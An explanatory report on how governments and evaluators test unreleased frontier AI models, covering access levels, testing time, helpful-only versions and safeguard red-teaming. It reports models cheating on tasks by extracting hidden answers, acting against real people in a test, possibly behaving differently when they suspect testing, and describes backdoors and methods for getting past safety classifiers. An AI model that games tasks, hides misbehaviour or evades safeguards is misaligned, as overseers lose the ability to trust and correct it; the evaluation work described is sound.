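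Butcher, relaying the same Telegraph report, credited the change to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan and wrote that it restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Politico's September story covered only OpenAI and Anthropic, so the restriction may have been wider than Politico knew, or the Telegraph may have been describing the institute's access in general.

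The reports also disagree on whether the White House had ordered the companies to withhold models or only asked them to. Either way, the reversal let developers share models again but did not require them to.

Anthropic, at least, seems to have resumed sharing. It launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November with a system card, a developer's report of its tests on a model. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the card two days later in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, which includes a section on UK AISI's testing. The institute very probably had the model before launch, because its results appeared so soon.

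The section is one of those on alignment, which cover how the model tends to behave, so it doesn't show whether UK AISI also resumed testing Anthropic's models for cyber capability. It is also unclear how long the institute had for testing, whether American testers went first, and whether the institute received a version with reduced safeguards. We also don't know whether it ever received Mythos 5.1. Ticong noted that, as of September, neither side had disclosed whether British researchers would get that model later.

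Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two verification programmes through which organisations can apply to use Mythos 5.2 in their own cybersecurity or biomedical research. These programmes cannot replace pre-release access, because a tester who applied after launch would be too late to influence it.

### The arguments for and against testing at home first

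The security case rests on the abilities of models like Mythos 5, which Anthropic claimed could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A government that gets such a model early can find and fix holes in its own systems. Until then, each additional tester is another place from which the model's findings could leak. Executive Order 14409 reflects similar reasoning in giving the American government access before other trusted partners.

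The argument is much weaker for a model that will go on general sale within days. Keeping it from British testers gives American defenders very little extra time, because the public, including hostile users, will soon have it too. British testers might otherwise receive a more dangerous version with its safeguards removed, but the developer could withhold that version and share the ordinary one.

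Britain also has systems to protect, and they run much of the same software as American ones. Butcher mentioned reports that the heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ had warned ministers about hostile states and terrorists using AI against sensitive infrastructure. If the American government tests a model first and doesn't share its findings with Britain, British systems stay exposed for longer.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, excluding British testers does not fix the biggest weakness, which is the developers' own security. But his warning is also a reason for caution about creating more accounts and copies, so it doesn't settle who should test first.

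A government that tests second mainly loses time before launch. As Ticong noted, a late review can still find problems, but it misses the period when the developer can change its safeguards before anyone uses the model. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. The researchers also worked with early safeguards and data from the classifiers while trying to get past the protections, and Anthropic changed its defences in response to what they found.

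Developers can repair some safeguards after launch. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's classifier in less than three weeks in June, but the model was off the market in the meantime. A classifier is also relatively easy to replace, while a dangerous tendency in the model itself may need further training. Developers also cannot take back answers that users have already received.

A second tester might have added useful evidence about Mythos 5.1. In Anthropic's own simulations, which Ticong described, the model took severely harmful actions in about three runs in ten, compared with about eight in ten for Mythos 5. Anthropic warned against using these figures to predict how the model would act in real use. UK AISI had recently seen Mythos 5 misbehave outside a simulation, so it was well placed to check whether Mythos 5.1 was better.

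A rule that American testers go first can also shorten British testing without banning it. Suppose a developer has a checkpoint ready 30 days before launch and American testers take three weeks. UK AISI would then have nine days, which under its 2024 scheme is enough only for a light round of automated tests. The developer would have to accept this limited British test or delay the launch, which would cost it money. Testing in parallel would avoid the problem, but the American government would no longer get to test the model before the British.

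UK AISI, the tester that has to wait, is also unusually well equipped. Stan cited Bloomberg's description of it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. The NSA may have far more to spend on testing, but it does not publish its budget.

### What a nationality rule means for custody

Under American law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. An export therefore need not cross a border, so a served version may cause difficulty even though the weights stay in the developer's data centre and only text travels.

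The June directive went further by requiring Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using the models at all, even remotely. Someone in London who typed questions into an account was therefore receiving something the government controlled. It is less clear whether a remote query counts as an export under the ordinary rules, without a special directive, because the user receives answers and not the underlying technology.

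Under a rule like June's, the tester's nationality matters more than the location of the weights. A British tester working in the developer's San Francisco office would be barred, even if the model never left the developer's machines. An American official would be allowed to hold a complete copy on a government computer in the United States, although losing that copy would be far worse than losing the British tester's password.

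Such a rule also requires the developer to know who is using each key, which is harder when an institute's staff share one account. Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users overnight, but a government institute can supply a list of names. A British exemption in June would therefore have been fairly simple to administer if the US government had agreed to it. An American evaluator with foreign employees would face the same checks and might have to take some of its experts off a test.

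The September request was less precise. The reports describe it as a request not to "share" models, which could mean issuing a login or handing over a file, so a cautious developer would have done neither.

These episodes also gave the British government a reason to want its own copy of a model's weights, and the American government a reason to prevent that. A developer can switch off a served version in minutes, as Anthropic did in June, and City AM reported on British fears of an AI "kill switch". A copy on British machines would keep running whatever Washington decided, although keeping it might breach export law.

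## What testers can do through a developer's API

An outside tester usually reaches an unreleased model through a login that the developer can switch off, as Anthropic did with everyone's in June. The tester queries the model through an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a server accepts from other programs. How much the tester can learn depends on which requests the server accepts, how many, and for how long.

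### Opening and closing a private endpoint

No developer appears to have published its full procedure, but evaluators' descriptions and recommendations make the usual steps fairly clear. The developer picks a checkpoint, loads it onto its servers and gives it an endpoint that only approved accounts can reach. It also decides which safeguards will run there, and may offer a second version with weaker ones.

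Next, the developer issues keys. The settings on each account determine which versions of the model the tester can query and what data come back with the answers. Hurel and colleagues recommend following a rule from ordinary computer security and giving each account only the access its holder needs for the job. For instance, a tester who is counting refusals doesn't need to retrain the model, so her account shouldn't allow it.

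The developer sets a rate limit, which caps how many prompts the tester can send per minute. A low limit makes a stolen API key less useful and saves computing power for paying customers. However, Charnock and colleagues point out that the limits on commercially available models may keep evaluators from collecting enough answers for a statistically significant result. A tester may therefore need a higher limit than a customer gets.

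The developer and the testers also have to agree on what the server records. A log of who connected and what they did helps the developer trace a leak, but a complete log also gives the developer the test questions. If its engineers later train the next model on those questions, even by accident, that model may do well on the test only because of that training.

Testers can connect their own software through the API. In agent tests, this includes the harness, the program that carries out the model's commands. The same model can do much better in one harness than in another, so testers need to know how the developer runs it. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied a guide for outside assessors on setting up the harness of Codex, its coding agent. Some tests will still fail for routine technical reasons, and fixing and repeating them uses up time in the access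 period.

When testing ends, the developer cancels the keys. Even a careful organisation can have an active key stolen. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys in March, though that key worked only for public models. But cancelling keys also stops outsiders from repeating a test on that checkpoint. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to the same version after newer ones replace it, so that others can replicate results and developers can't publish only their best runs.

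### What an endpoint can return besides answers

A public chatbot normally shows the user only the finished answer. The server calculates far more data to produce that answer, and the developer can choose to send some of it to a tester.

One example is the model's raw reasoning, or chain of thought. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but public products often hide it or show only a summary. The full text can help a tester tell whether a model that failed a task was unable to do it or declined to try. It can also show that the model suspects it is being tested. METR, which had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, observed the model reasoning about its evaluation environment.

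An endpoint can also return the probability the model gives to each possible next token (a word or word fragment), usually as a logarithm called a log-probability.

With fine-tuning access, the tester uploads example texts, the developer's server trains a separate version of the model on them, and the tester queries that version. This is useful when a model refuses to answer, because a little extra training may remove the refusal and show whether the model already had the knowledge. The new weights, like the original ones, stay on the developer's machines.

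Access to activations, the intermediate numbers that the model calculates while it processes text, goes deeper still. A tester can train a simple detector on them, for example to check whether the model internally represents a statement as false while outputting it as true. She might also change the activations partway through a calculation to see how the answer changes. Gradients, another kind of internal data, measure how much a slight change to the input or the weights would shift an output.

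Testers can do all of this while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The tester's program sends the server a text and requests the activations from, say, the thirtieth layer, which the server computes and returns as a list of numbers. The activations can be too large to send easily. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 activations in each would produce a million numbers per token, or about two gigabytes for a 1,000-token answer at two bytes per number. It would often be easier for the tester to send her analysis program to the server and receive only the results.

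Even API access can reveal part of a model's architecture. Charnock and colleagues cite 2024 research by Nicholas Carlini and others showing that outsiders could work out a model's hidden dimension from the probabilities it returned. The hidden dimension is the length, *h*, of the list of numbers the model computes just before it chooses a token. The model multiplies this list by a fixed table to get a score for each token in its vocabulary, so every set of scores is a combination of the same *h* columns, whatever the prompt. Someone who collects the scores for more than *h* different prompts can count how many sets are linearly independent, and the count will stop rising at *h*.

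This number describes the model's design and doesn't help anyone run it. But Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients could help someone recover internal parameters, perhaps even weights. Such attacks require many unusual requests, which a developer can limit and log.

### The three access levels

Charnock and colleagues sort these possibilities into the three access levels that they matched to the EU's Code of Practice. Each level includes everything in the level before it:

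| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, raw reasoning, several checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions), topics in the training data, description and performance of the safeguards, brief assurances about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Adds token probabilities, fine-tuning on the tester's own data, control over how the server picks tokens, and the safety classifiers' responses | Adds the settings used in deployment and a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
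| AL3 | Adds full access to activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the tester defines, and direct access to the classifiers | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and the thresholds at which filters act | More than 20 business days |

AL1 includes more access than the phrase "black-box access" suggests. A tester who can only type questions into the finished product for a few days has much less access than AL1 provides.

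Papers also use the labels differently. Hurel and her co-authors adopted the three levels but put raw reasoning and system prompts in AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put them in AL1. A developer that gave testers raw reasoning and no other internals could describe that access as AL1 or AL2, depending on which paper it followed.

Developers have already provided most of what AL2 adds, though not necessarily all to the same tester at the same time. By 2023, OpenAI had let some outsiders fine-tune its models on their own data and see token probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic later gave UK AISI and CAISI classifier scores and other details of their safeguards. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI credited this access with making its evaluations possible. Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers can clearly provide AL2.

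AL3 is less proven. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. The evidence for its value comes from models whose weights anyone can download. There is little reason to think the methods would fail on a closed model, but no one had shown that a developer could provide this access safely in the weeks before a launch.

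### How many answers a tester needs

If a model does something dangerous in one answer out of 10,000, and each answer is independent, a tester who reads *n* answers has a 0.9999ⁿ chance of seeing nothing dangerous. For 1,000 answers, that chance is about 90.5%, so she has about a 9.5% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

Suppose a model shows a behaviour in one of every 10,000 answers. For a tester to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the chance of missing it in all *n* answers, 0.9999ⁿ, must fall to 0.05. That gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999), or about 30,000 answers. In that many answers, she should expect to see the behaviour only about three times, which is enough to know that it exists but not to measure its rate precisely.

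Finding no harmful behaviour in a sample of answers is weak evidence that a model is safe. After 1,000 answers without any, a tester can rule out with 95% confidence only behaviours that occur more often than about once in 330 answers. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers would appear about 100 times a day in a product that gives a million answers daily.

If the answers are short, 30,000 of them is not many. At 60 prompts a minute the job takes a little over eight hours. Agent tests are much slower, since the model may work for an hour on each one. Suppose the rate limit lets the tester run 20 of these at once, day and night, which makes 480 runs a day:

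- In one week she completes 3,360 runs and has a 29% chance of seeing the behaviour.
- In four weeks, the equivalent of 20 business days, she completes 13,440 runs and has a 74% chance.
- A 95% chance takes about 62 days.

Doubling the rate limit would halve the 62 days, but not the time people need to design the tests, fix them and read the results.

Token probabilities can shorten the work far more. Suppose the dangerous behaviour is a single word, such as answering "yes" when someone asks the model to switch off a monitoring system. If the model would say yes once in 10,000 times, the server calculates that probability, 0.0001, before it picks a word. If the endpoint returns this number, the tester can get it with one query instead of estimating it from tens of thousands of samples.

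For a longer answer, she can supply the exact text and multiply the probabilities of its tokens. If a dangerous command consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.1, the model will write it about once in 10,000 attempts. This works only if the endpoint reports the probability of any token she asks about. Many endpoints report only the few most likely tokens, which would rarely include the one she is looking for.

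The method works less well when a model can express the same plan in countless ways, because the tester would have to add up the probabilities of all of them. If the model reasons before answering, she has to sample many chains of thought and read the probability of "yes" at the end of each. A few dozen samples are enough if that probability is close to 0.0001 every time. But if one chain of thought in 10,000 leads to an almost certain yes and all the others to an almost certain no, she needs as many samples as she would without seeing the probabilities. Charnock and colleagues suggest that deeper access can partly offset a short testing period, but this is true mainly for behaviours whose probability can be estimated from a few samples.

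### The argument that black-box tests are not enough

These calculations all assume that the tester's prompts resemble the ones that will cause trouble. But a model might misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. Researchers call this a backdoor. If no test prompt contains the phrase, testers won't find the backdoor, even if they collect 30 million answers instead of 30,000.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argues that auditors should have white-box access as well as what it calls outside-the-box access, which covers documents, training data and the developer's own test results. As Hurel and her co-authors summarise the argument, black-box testers can try only a limited number of inputs, and their own biases influence which ones they choose. Without knowing how the model works, they may also misjudge what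 caused an answer.

Access to a model's internals, such as its gradients, helps testers get past its refusals. A black-box tester has to revise the prompt by trial and error, while a tester with gradients can calculate which changes to the prompt would make the forbidden answer more likely, apply them and repeat. Charnock and colleagues cite studies of open models in which testers who altered a model's internals found harmful abilities that prompting alone had not revealed.

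The argument for deeper access applies mostly when testers find nothing dangerous, because testers with more access are less likely to have missed something. A tester who gets a working attack plan out of a model by typing questions doesn't need to see its activations to know that the model is dangerous.

Developers fear tampering as well as the loss of trade secrets, according to Hurel and colleagues, whose workshops included frontier developers. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. If a record of successful attacks on a safety classifier leaked, it would also be useful to criminals. The developer's staff also have to set up and supervise the access, often when they are busy with a launch.

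Casper and his colleagues reply that developers can manage these risks by serving the internals through an API, inviting testers on site and using contracts. This seems right for token probabilities and classifier scores, which reveal comparatively little and which developers have shared before. It is less convincing for activations and gradients, because the security risk is greater and a server built to answer customers quickly may need substantial engineering before it can return them. The developers' objection is a fair reason to hold back some of AL3 for now, but a poor one for refusing AL2.

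### What testers received for named models

Contracted evaluators and government testers have mostly had black-box access, sometimes with the model's raw reasoning. In one of the better-documented cases, OpenAI let METR query the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol through the API, with raw reasoning. OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk. METR's access to the model was roughly AL1 on the scale in Charnock and colleagues' paper, though METR's summary doesn't give the number of days of access.

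Even so, METR couldn't reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of software task (measured by how long a skilled human would need) that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR relied partly on test scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

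METR had the checkpoint that OpenAI was about to release, but testers often work with something else. UK AISI, for example, tested a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. With GPT-5.5, the safeguards changed. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed a problem and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed that the launch configuration blocked every verified serious jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the safeguards) for cyberattacks. UK AISI could not check this properly, and Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. OpenAI's campaigns are some evidence, but they don't replace a test by an institute that OpenAI doesn't pay.

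Sometimes even the name of the tested model is ambiguous. GPT-5 was a family of models, and METR's August 2025 report didn't make clear which one it had evaluated. Lucas Sato of METR later confirmed in an online discussion that it was gpt-5-thinking and agreed that the report should have said so. Brundage and colleagues propose that every assessment should list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when one of them changes. Under this rule, a safeguard test would lapse when the developer introduced a new classifier, but a test of the model's knowledge might not.

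System cards often identify the testers without making the terms of their access clear. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research, and a UK AISI test of monitorability, meaning how easily an overseer can detect misbehaviour. These headings show that the testers had some form of access, but not its length or depth.

### A week or 20 business days

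The clearest figures on testing time concern two Anthropic models from 2025. Citing the system cards, Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Elsewhere in the paper, they say evaluators had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5.

The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The testers of Sonnet 4.5 had no more than a week, or five business days. That doesn't by itself prove a breach, because the Code leaves room for exceptions. Sonnet 4 came out before the Commission published the Code in July 2025, but Sonnet 4.5 came out afterwards, and a new frontier model isn't an obvious exception.

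Charnock and colleagues' taxonomy includes testing periods longer than 20 business days, but they found no developer that appeared to have granted one. They write that with three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run only the tests they already have, because they lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model or repeat those that failed. Evaluators can still find obvious problems in that time. They may also find that a model suspects it is being tested, without being able to determine how that affects the results. Apollo Research, for example, was concerned that Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception might partly reflect the model's awareness that it was in a test.

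Besides their launch dates, developers have a good reason to prefer shorter testing periods, because a tester who starts 20 business days before release may study a version that nobody will use. A developer could reduce this problem by giving testers an early checkpoint for the slow work, then the final checkpoint for a few days to repeat the most important tests. This would require two rounds of set-up, but most of the tests would already be working by the second.

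More time also makes other kinds of access more useful. Charnock and colleagues note that detailed information about a model is of little use to an evaluator who has no time to read it. Information also can't fully replace access to the model. For example, a tester with the complete training data might still miss a backdoor that she could have found in the activations.

### Information in place of model access

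Some questions about risk concern the company more than the model. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly and that OpenAI had caught and disclosed the incidents, but it worried that a later model might merely be better at hiding its misbehavior. METR wrote that a traditional test before release could not settle this, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

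Developers have started to share such information. Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts of its report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which METR assessed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic did the same for Claude Opus 4.6, according to METR (2026).

A broader exercise followed for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. The exercise wasn't tied to any launch, so it could cover models the companies might never release.

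The four companies in the pilot had no right to approve the final report, whereas OpenAI could legally have blocked METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on non-public information. But any of the four could have left the pilot partway through without METR telling anyone. They could also remove non-public details about themselves, and METR disclosed a removal only if it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admitted that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, explaining that its work depends on good relations with the companies.

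METR went further at Anthropic later in the year, when it investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared, which included training metrics, the computing power used for each kind of training, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model.

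METR's access was almost the reverse of what testers get through an ordinary API. It had a great deal of information and 11 weeks to study it, but could not freely run its own experiments on the models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. The scores of internal models, which METR could not have obtained by querying a single checkpoint, made that argument much harder to defend.

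But readers can check little of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

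Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a rival could learn from details of how the company trains its models. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but because they can't see it, the public has to trust METR's judgement.

Anthropic shared a private version of its August risk report with METR, which was free to disagree and did so in part. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

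This information also depends on the developer's honesty about what it shows and what it leaves out. Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how much the auditor has to trust the company's word. They think the highest level, at which an auditor could rule out serious deception, is not yet feasible. Interviews and raw data make it harder for a developer to mislead outside evaluators, but the evaluators may not know which documents to ask for.

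Anthropic has since tried to narrow that gap. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and said it was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. The METR team has six researchers, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

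Under these terms Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can demand cuts only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified. The November assessment appeared three weeks after this announcement, but Anthropic could still remove anything non-public from it.

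## Versions with safeguards reduced or removed

To learn how a model would handle a task it refuses to do, a tester needs a version that will attempt it, because interviews and internal documents can't show this. A developer can make such a version by changing the model's weights or the system around them. Only the first method creates another set of weights to secure.

### How developers make an unfiltered version

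A helpful-only version lacks harmlessness training, the part of training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. A developer can make one by branching off a checkpoint from before that training, or by training the refusals out of a later one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that outside testers received versions "without harmlessness training", and it also mentions helpful-only versions whose safeguards were "trained away".

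Either method produces weights that differ from the released model's, so the developer normally has a second full set to store, protect and eventually delete. The developer could save space by storing only the differences between the two sets, but anyone who obtained both the differences and the original weights would have the helpful-only model.

Switching off the classifiers does not change the model's weights. The developer can run a second endpoint without classifiers, or add a setting to the tester's account that makes the existing server skip them. It can also exempt the account from automatic bans, so that a tester can send hundreds of forbidden prompts without losing access. When the test ends, the developer changes the settings back and has no extra copy of the weights to delete.

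Each of these changes leaves other safeguards in place:

| What the developer does | New set of model weights? | What can still stop the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a helpful-only version | Normally yes | Classifiers and account bans, if left on |
| Switches off the classifiers | No | The model's own refusals, account bans |
| Exempts the account from bans | No | The model's own refusals, classifiers |

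A tester who wants no restrictions needs all three. An announcement that a tester received a model with "reduced safeguards" could refer to any one of them.

Some classifiers also depend on the internals of the model they protect. The cyber safeguard on Fable 5 starts with a probe, a small detector that reads the model's activations. If the probe flags something, a separate language model helps decide whether to block the conversation. A probe works only with the model it was built for, so Anthropic had to train a new one when it put similar safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8 for outsiders to attack. A helpful-only version might need its own probe.

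### One set of weights sold as Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released the same weights under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of frontier AI models. When a classifier flagged a prompt in Anthropic's apps, the older Opus 4.8 answered it. The API blocked flagged prompts unless the customer had opted into the same fallback. Mythos 5 did not have the cybersecurity safeguards.

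Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos. In cybersecurity, their performance differed greatly. In an Anthropic test of turning known Firefox crashes into a working exploit, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts without safeguards, and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Anthropic left Fable's scores on its cyber capability tests out of the system card because the classifiers triggered so consistently that Fable, with the fallback on, would have scored almost the same as Opus 4.8. On another cyber benchmark, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs. Anthropic's launch post did include cyber results for Fable with the fallback off, and the model made no progress on the tasks. An outsider who ran these tests through an ordinary Fable account with the fallback on would mostly have been testing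 a different, weaker model.

However, Mythos 5 was not a helpful-only model. In a test of single harmful requests across 16 policy areas, it responded harmlessly 97.09% of the time with no classifiers running. Fable 5, with its classifiers on, did so 96.94% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Refusal training apparently accounted for nearly all the harmless responses to this broad range of requests, while the classifiers mattered in the few fields they were built for.

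A version's name doesn't fully identify which safeguards are active. Anthropic planned to give some biologists a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cyber safeguards still in place. It called this version Fable 5 in one passage of its launch post and Mythos 5 in another. A test report therefore needs to list each active safeguard.

Ticong reported that Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 again shared one underlying model. UK AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before its release. It could query the same weights afterwards through the public Fable 5.1, but only with the classifiers in place.

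### Why testers want them

Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 dangerous tasks and completes 30 of the other 40. Its score is 30%, but it could be capable of completing anywhere from 30% to 90% of the tasks, depending on how many of the 60 refused tasks it could do. Anthropic found that some of its automated tests on known biological weapons had this problem, so it ran them on a helpful-only version of the model.

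The abilities that safeguards hide matter even if the public will only get the protected version, because safeguards can fail. Developers also use the results of tests with safeguards reduced or removed to decide how strong the safeguards should be and how carefully to guard the model's weights.

To test safeguards, evaluators need an unprotected version of the model for comparison. Suppose attackers complete four of 100 dangerous tasks on the protected model. If they could complete 80 on the unprotected version, the safeguards prevented 95% of those completions. If they could complete only five, the safeguards prevented just one, and the low number mostly reflects a weak model. The same safeguards might then fail badly on a stronger model.

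For its cyber tests, Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would point to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. Its automated attacker completed 5% of the tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7, both with their default safeguards.

Testers can also switch off one safeguard at a time to see what each contributes. If a classifier misses five in 100 harmful prompts, and the model on its own would answer ten in 100, about one in 200 should get through both, assuming the two fail independently. But the same disguised prompt may get past both, and as many as one in 20 could then get through, so testers still have to test the complete system.

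Turning off account bans saves testers time, but it can make an attack look easier than it would be for a criminal. OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) that UK AISI's later attacks on its biological safeguards triggered many warnings during their development. A real attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing. Testers exempt from bans should therefore report how many warnings they triggered as well as whether the attack succeeded.

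A thorough evaluation may need different versions of a model for different questions. UK AISI measured Mythos 5's cyber skills on early checkpoints and found that the model could take over a small simulated company network from start to finish in six of ten attempts. For its safeguard tests, UK AISI attacked the final launch version of Fable 5's safeguards. Its testers could get answers to single harmful questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get through several steps of a longer task but could not reliably complete one.

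Maynard raised these interim results with Narayan in July. UK AISI warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models by the time taken, because its staff had spent part of that time adapting their methods to longer tasks. Still, from the two tests together, a reader can tell roughly what the model could do without its safeguards and how hard they were to bypass.

### What government testers have received

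The fullest accounts date from 12 September 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI both described their work with the two government institutes. Anthropic said in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it had supplied models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. The helpful-only versions also helped them measure capability and score how harmful an answer was.

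The testers also had early classifiers and could see their scores. A score shows a tester whether each change to a prompt brings her closer to getting past the classifier, which she can't tell from a result of only "blocked" or "allowed". The company also gave the testers details of how the safeguards fitted together, lists of known weaknesses, and its content rules, including specific requests that the classifiers were supposed to block.

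Government testers found several weaknesses, some before release and some after. Anthropic fixed individual flaws, and after one discovery it restructured its safeguards because a patch would have left similar attacks possible. It was still using another finding to improve its defences when it published the account.

Anthropic mostly credited "government red-teamers" together, so its account doesn't show whether CAISI and UK AISI received the same versions. OpenAI distinguished between them. From May 2025, UK AISI tested the biological safeguards on GPT-5 and on ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web for its user. For this it received:

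- prototypes of the safeguards
- helpful-only versions with "certain guardrails removed"
- OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse
- the raw reasoning of the models that monitor conversations
- custom configurations with some protections and the account bans switched off.

The phrase "certain guardrails" suggests that even these helpful-only versions may have kept some protections. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its classifiers. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end.

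For CAISI, OpenAI mentioned only early access to ChatGPT Agent. CAISI's staff used that access to learn how the product worked, and attacked the public version only after launch. They found two security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. OpenAI also said that CAISI had been testing its models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities for more than a year, but did not say whether the safeguards were on.

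Both companies had an interest in presenting the work as a success, and their posts don't list any requests they turned down. But AISI has confirmed that both gave it in-depth access, including non-public tools.

NIST said in its May 2026 announcement that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. This appears to describe an established practice, which suggests that it refers at least partly to CAISI's older partners, OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST did not specify what Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI supplied, and did not mention Meta, so the statement doesn't show whether any of these four companies gave CAISI a helpful-only version, an endpoint without classifiers, or neither. "Frequently" also implies that CAISI sometimes tests models with all their safeguards on, which may be by choice, since testing safeguards requires them to be on.

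Britain had similar access in the summer of 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute, as a trusted partner, can disable developers' cyber classifiers to find out what a model can really do. It had disabled them in July, when agents in one of its tests acted against real people and organisations. The report refers to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol "with cyber classifiers … disabled", which suggests a change of settings rather than a separately trained model.

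When Fable 5 returned to the market, Anthropic said it would give designated US government partners expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its own staff would work alongside the testers. Anthropic did not explicitly promise a version without safeguards, but the independent capability tests it described would be hard to do properly without one.

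### Whether the results apply to the released model

If a developer only switches off the classifiers, the tester is testing the same weights that the public will use. The results show what the model can do, but not what an ordinary user can easily get from it.

A helpful-only version is a less certain guide to the released model's abilities, because the training that removes refusals may also damage some of the model's skills. The developer may also have made the version from an early checkpoint and kept improving the main model afterwards. In either case, the released model would be more capable than the tests suggested. It could instead be less capable than they suggested if harmlessness training reduces a model's abilities.

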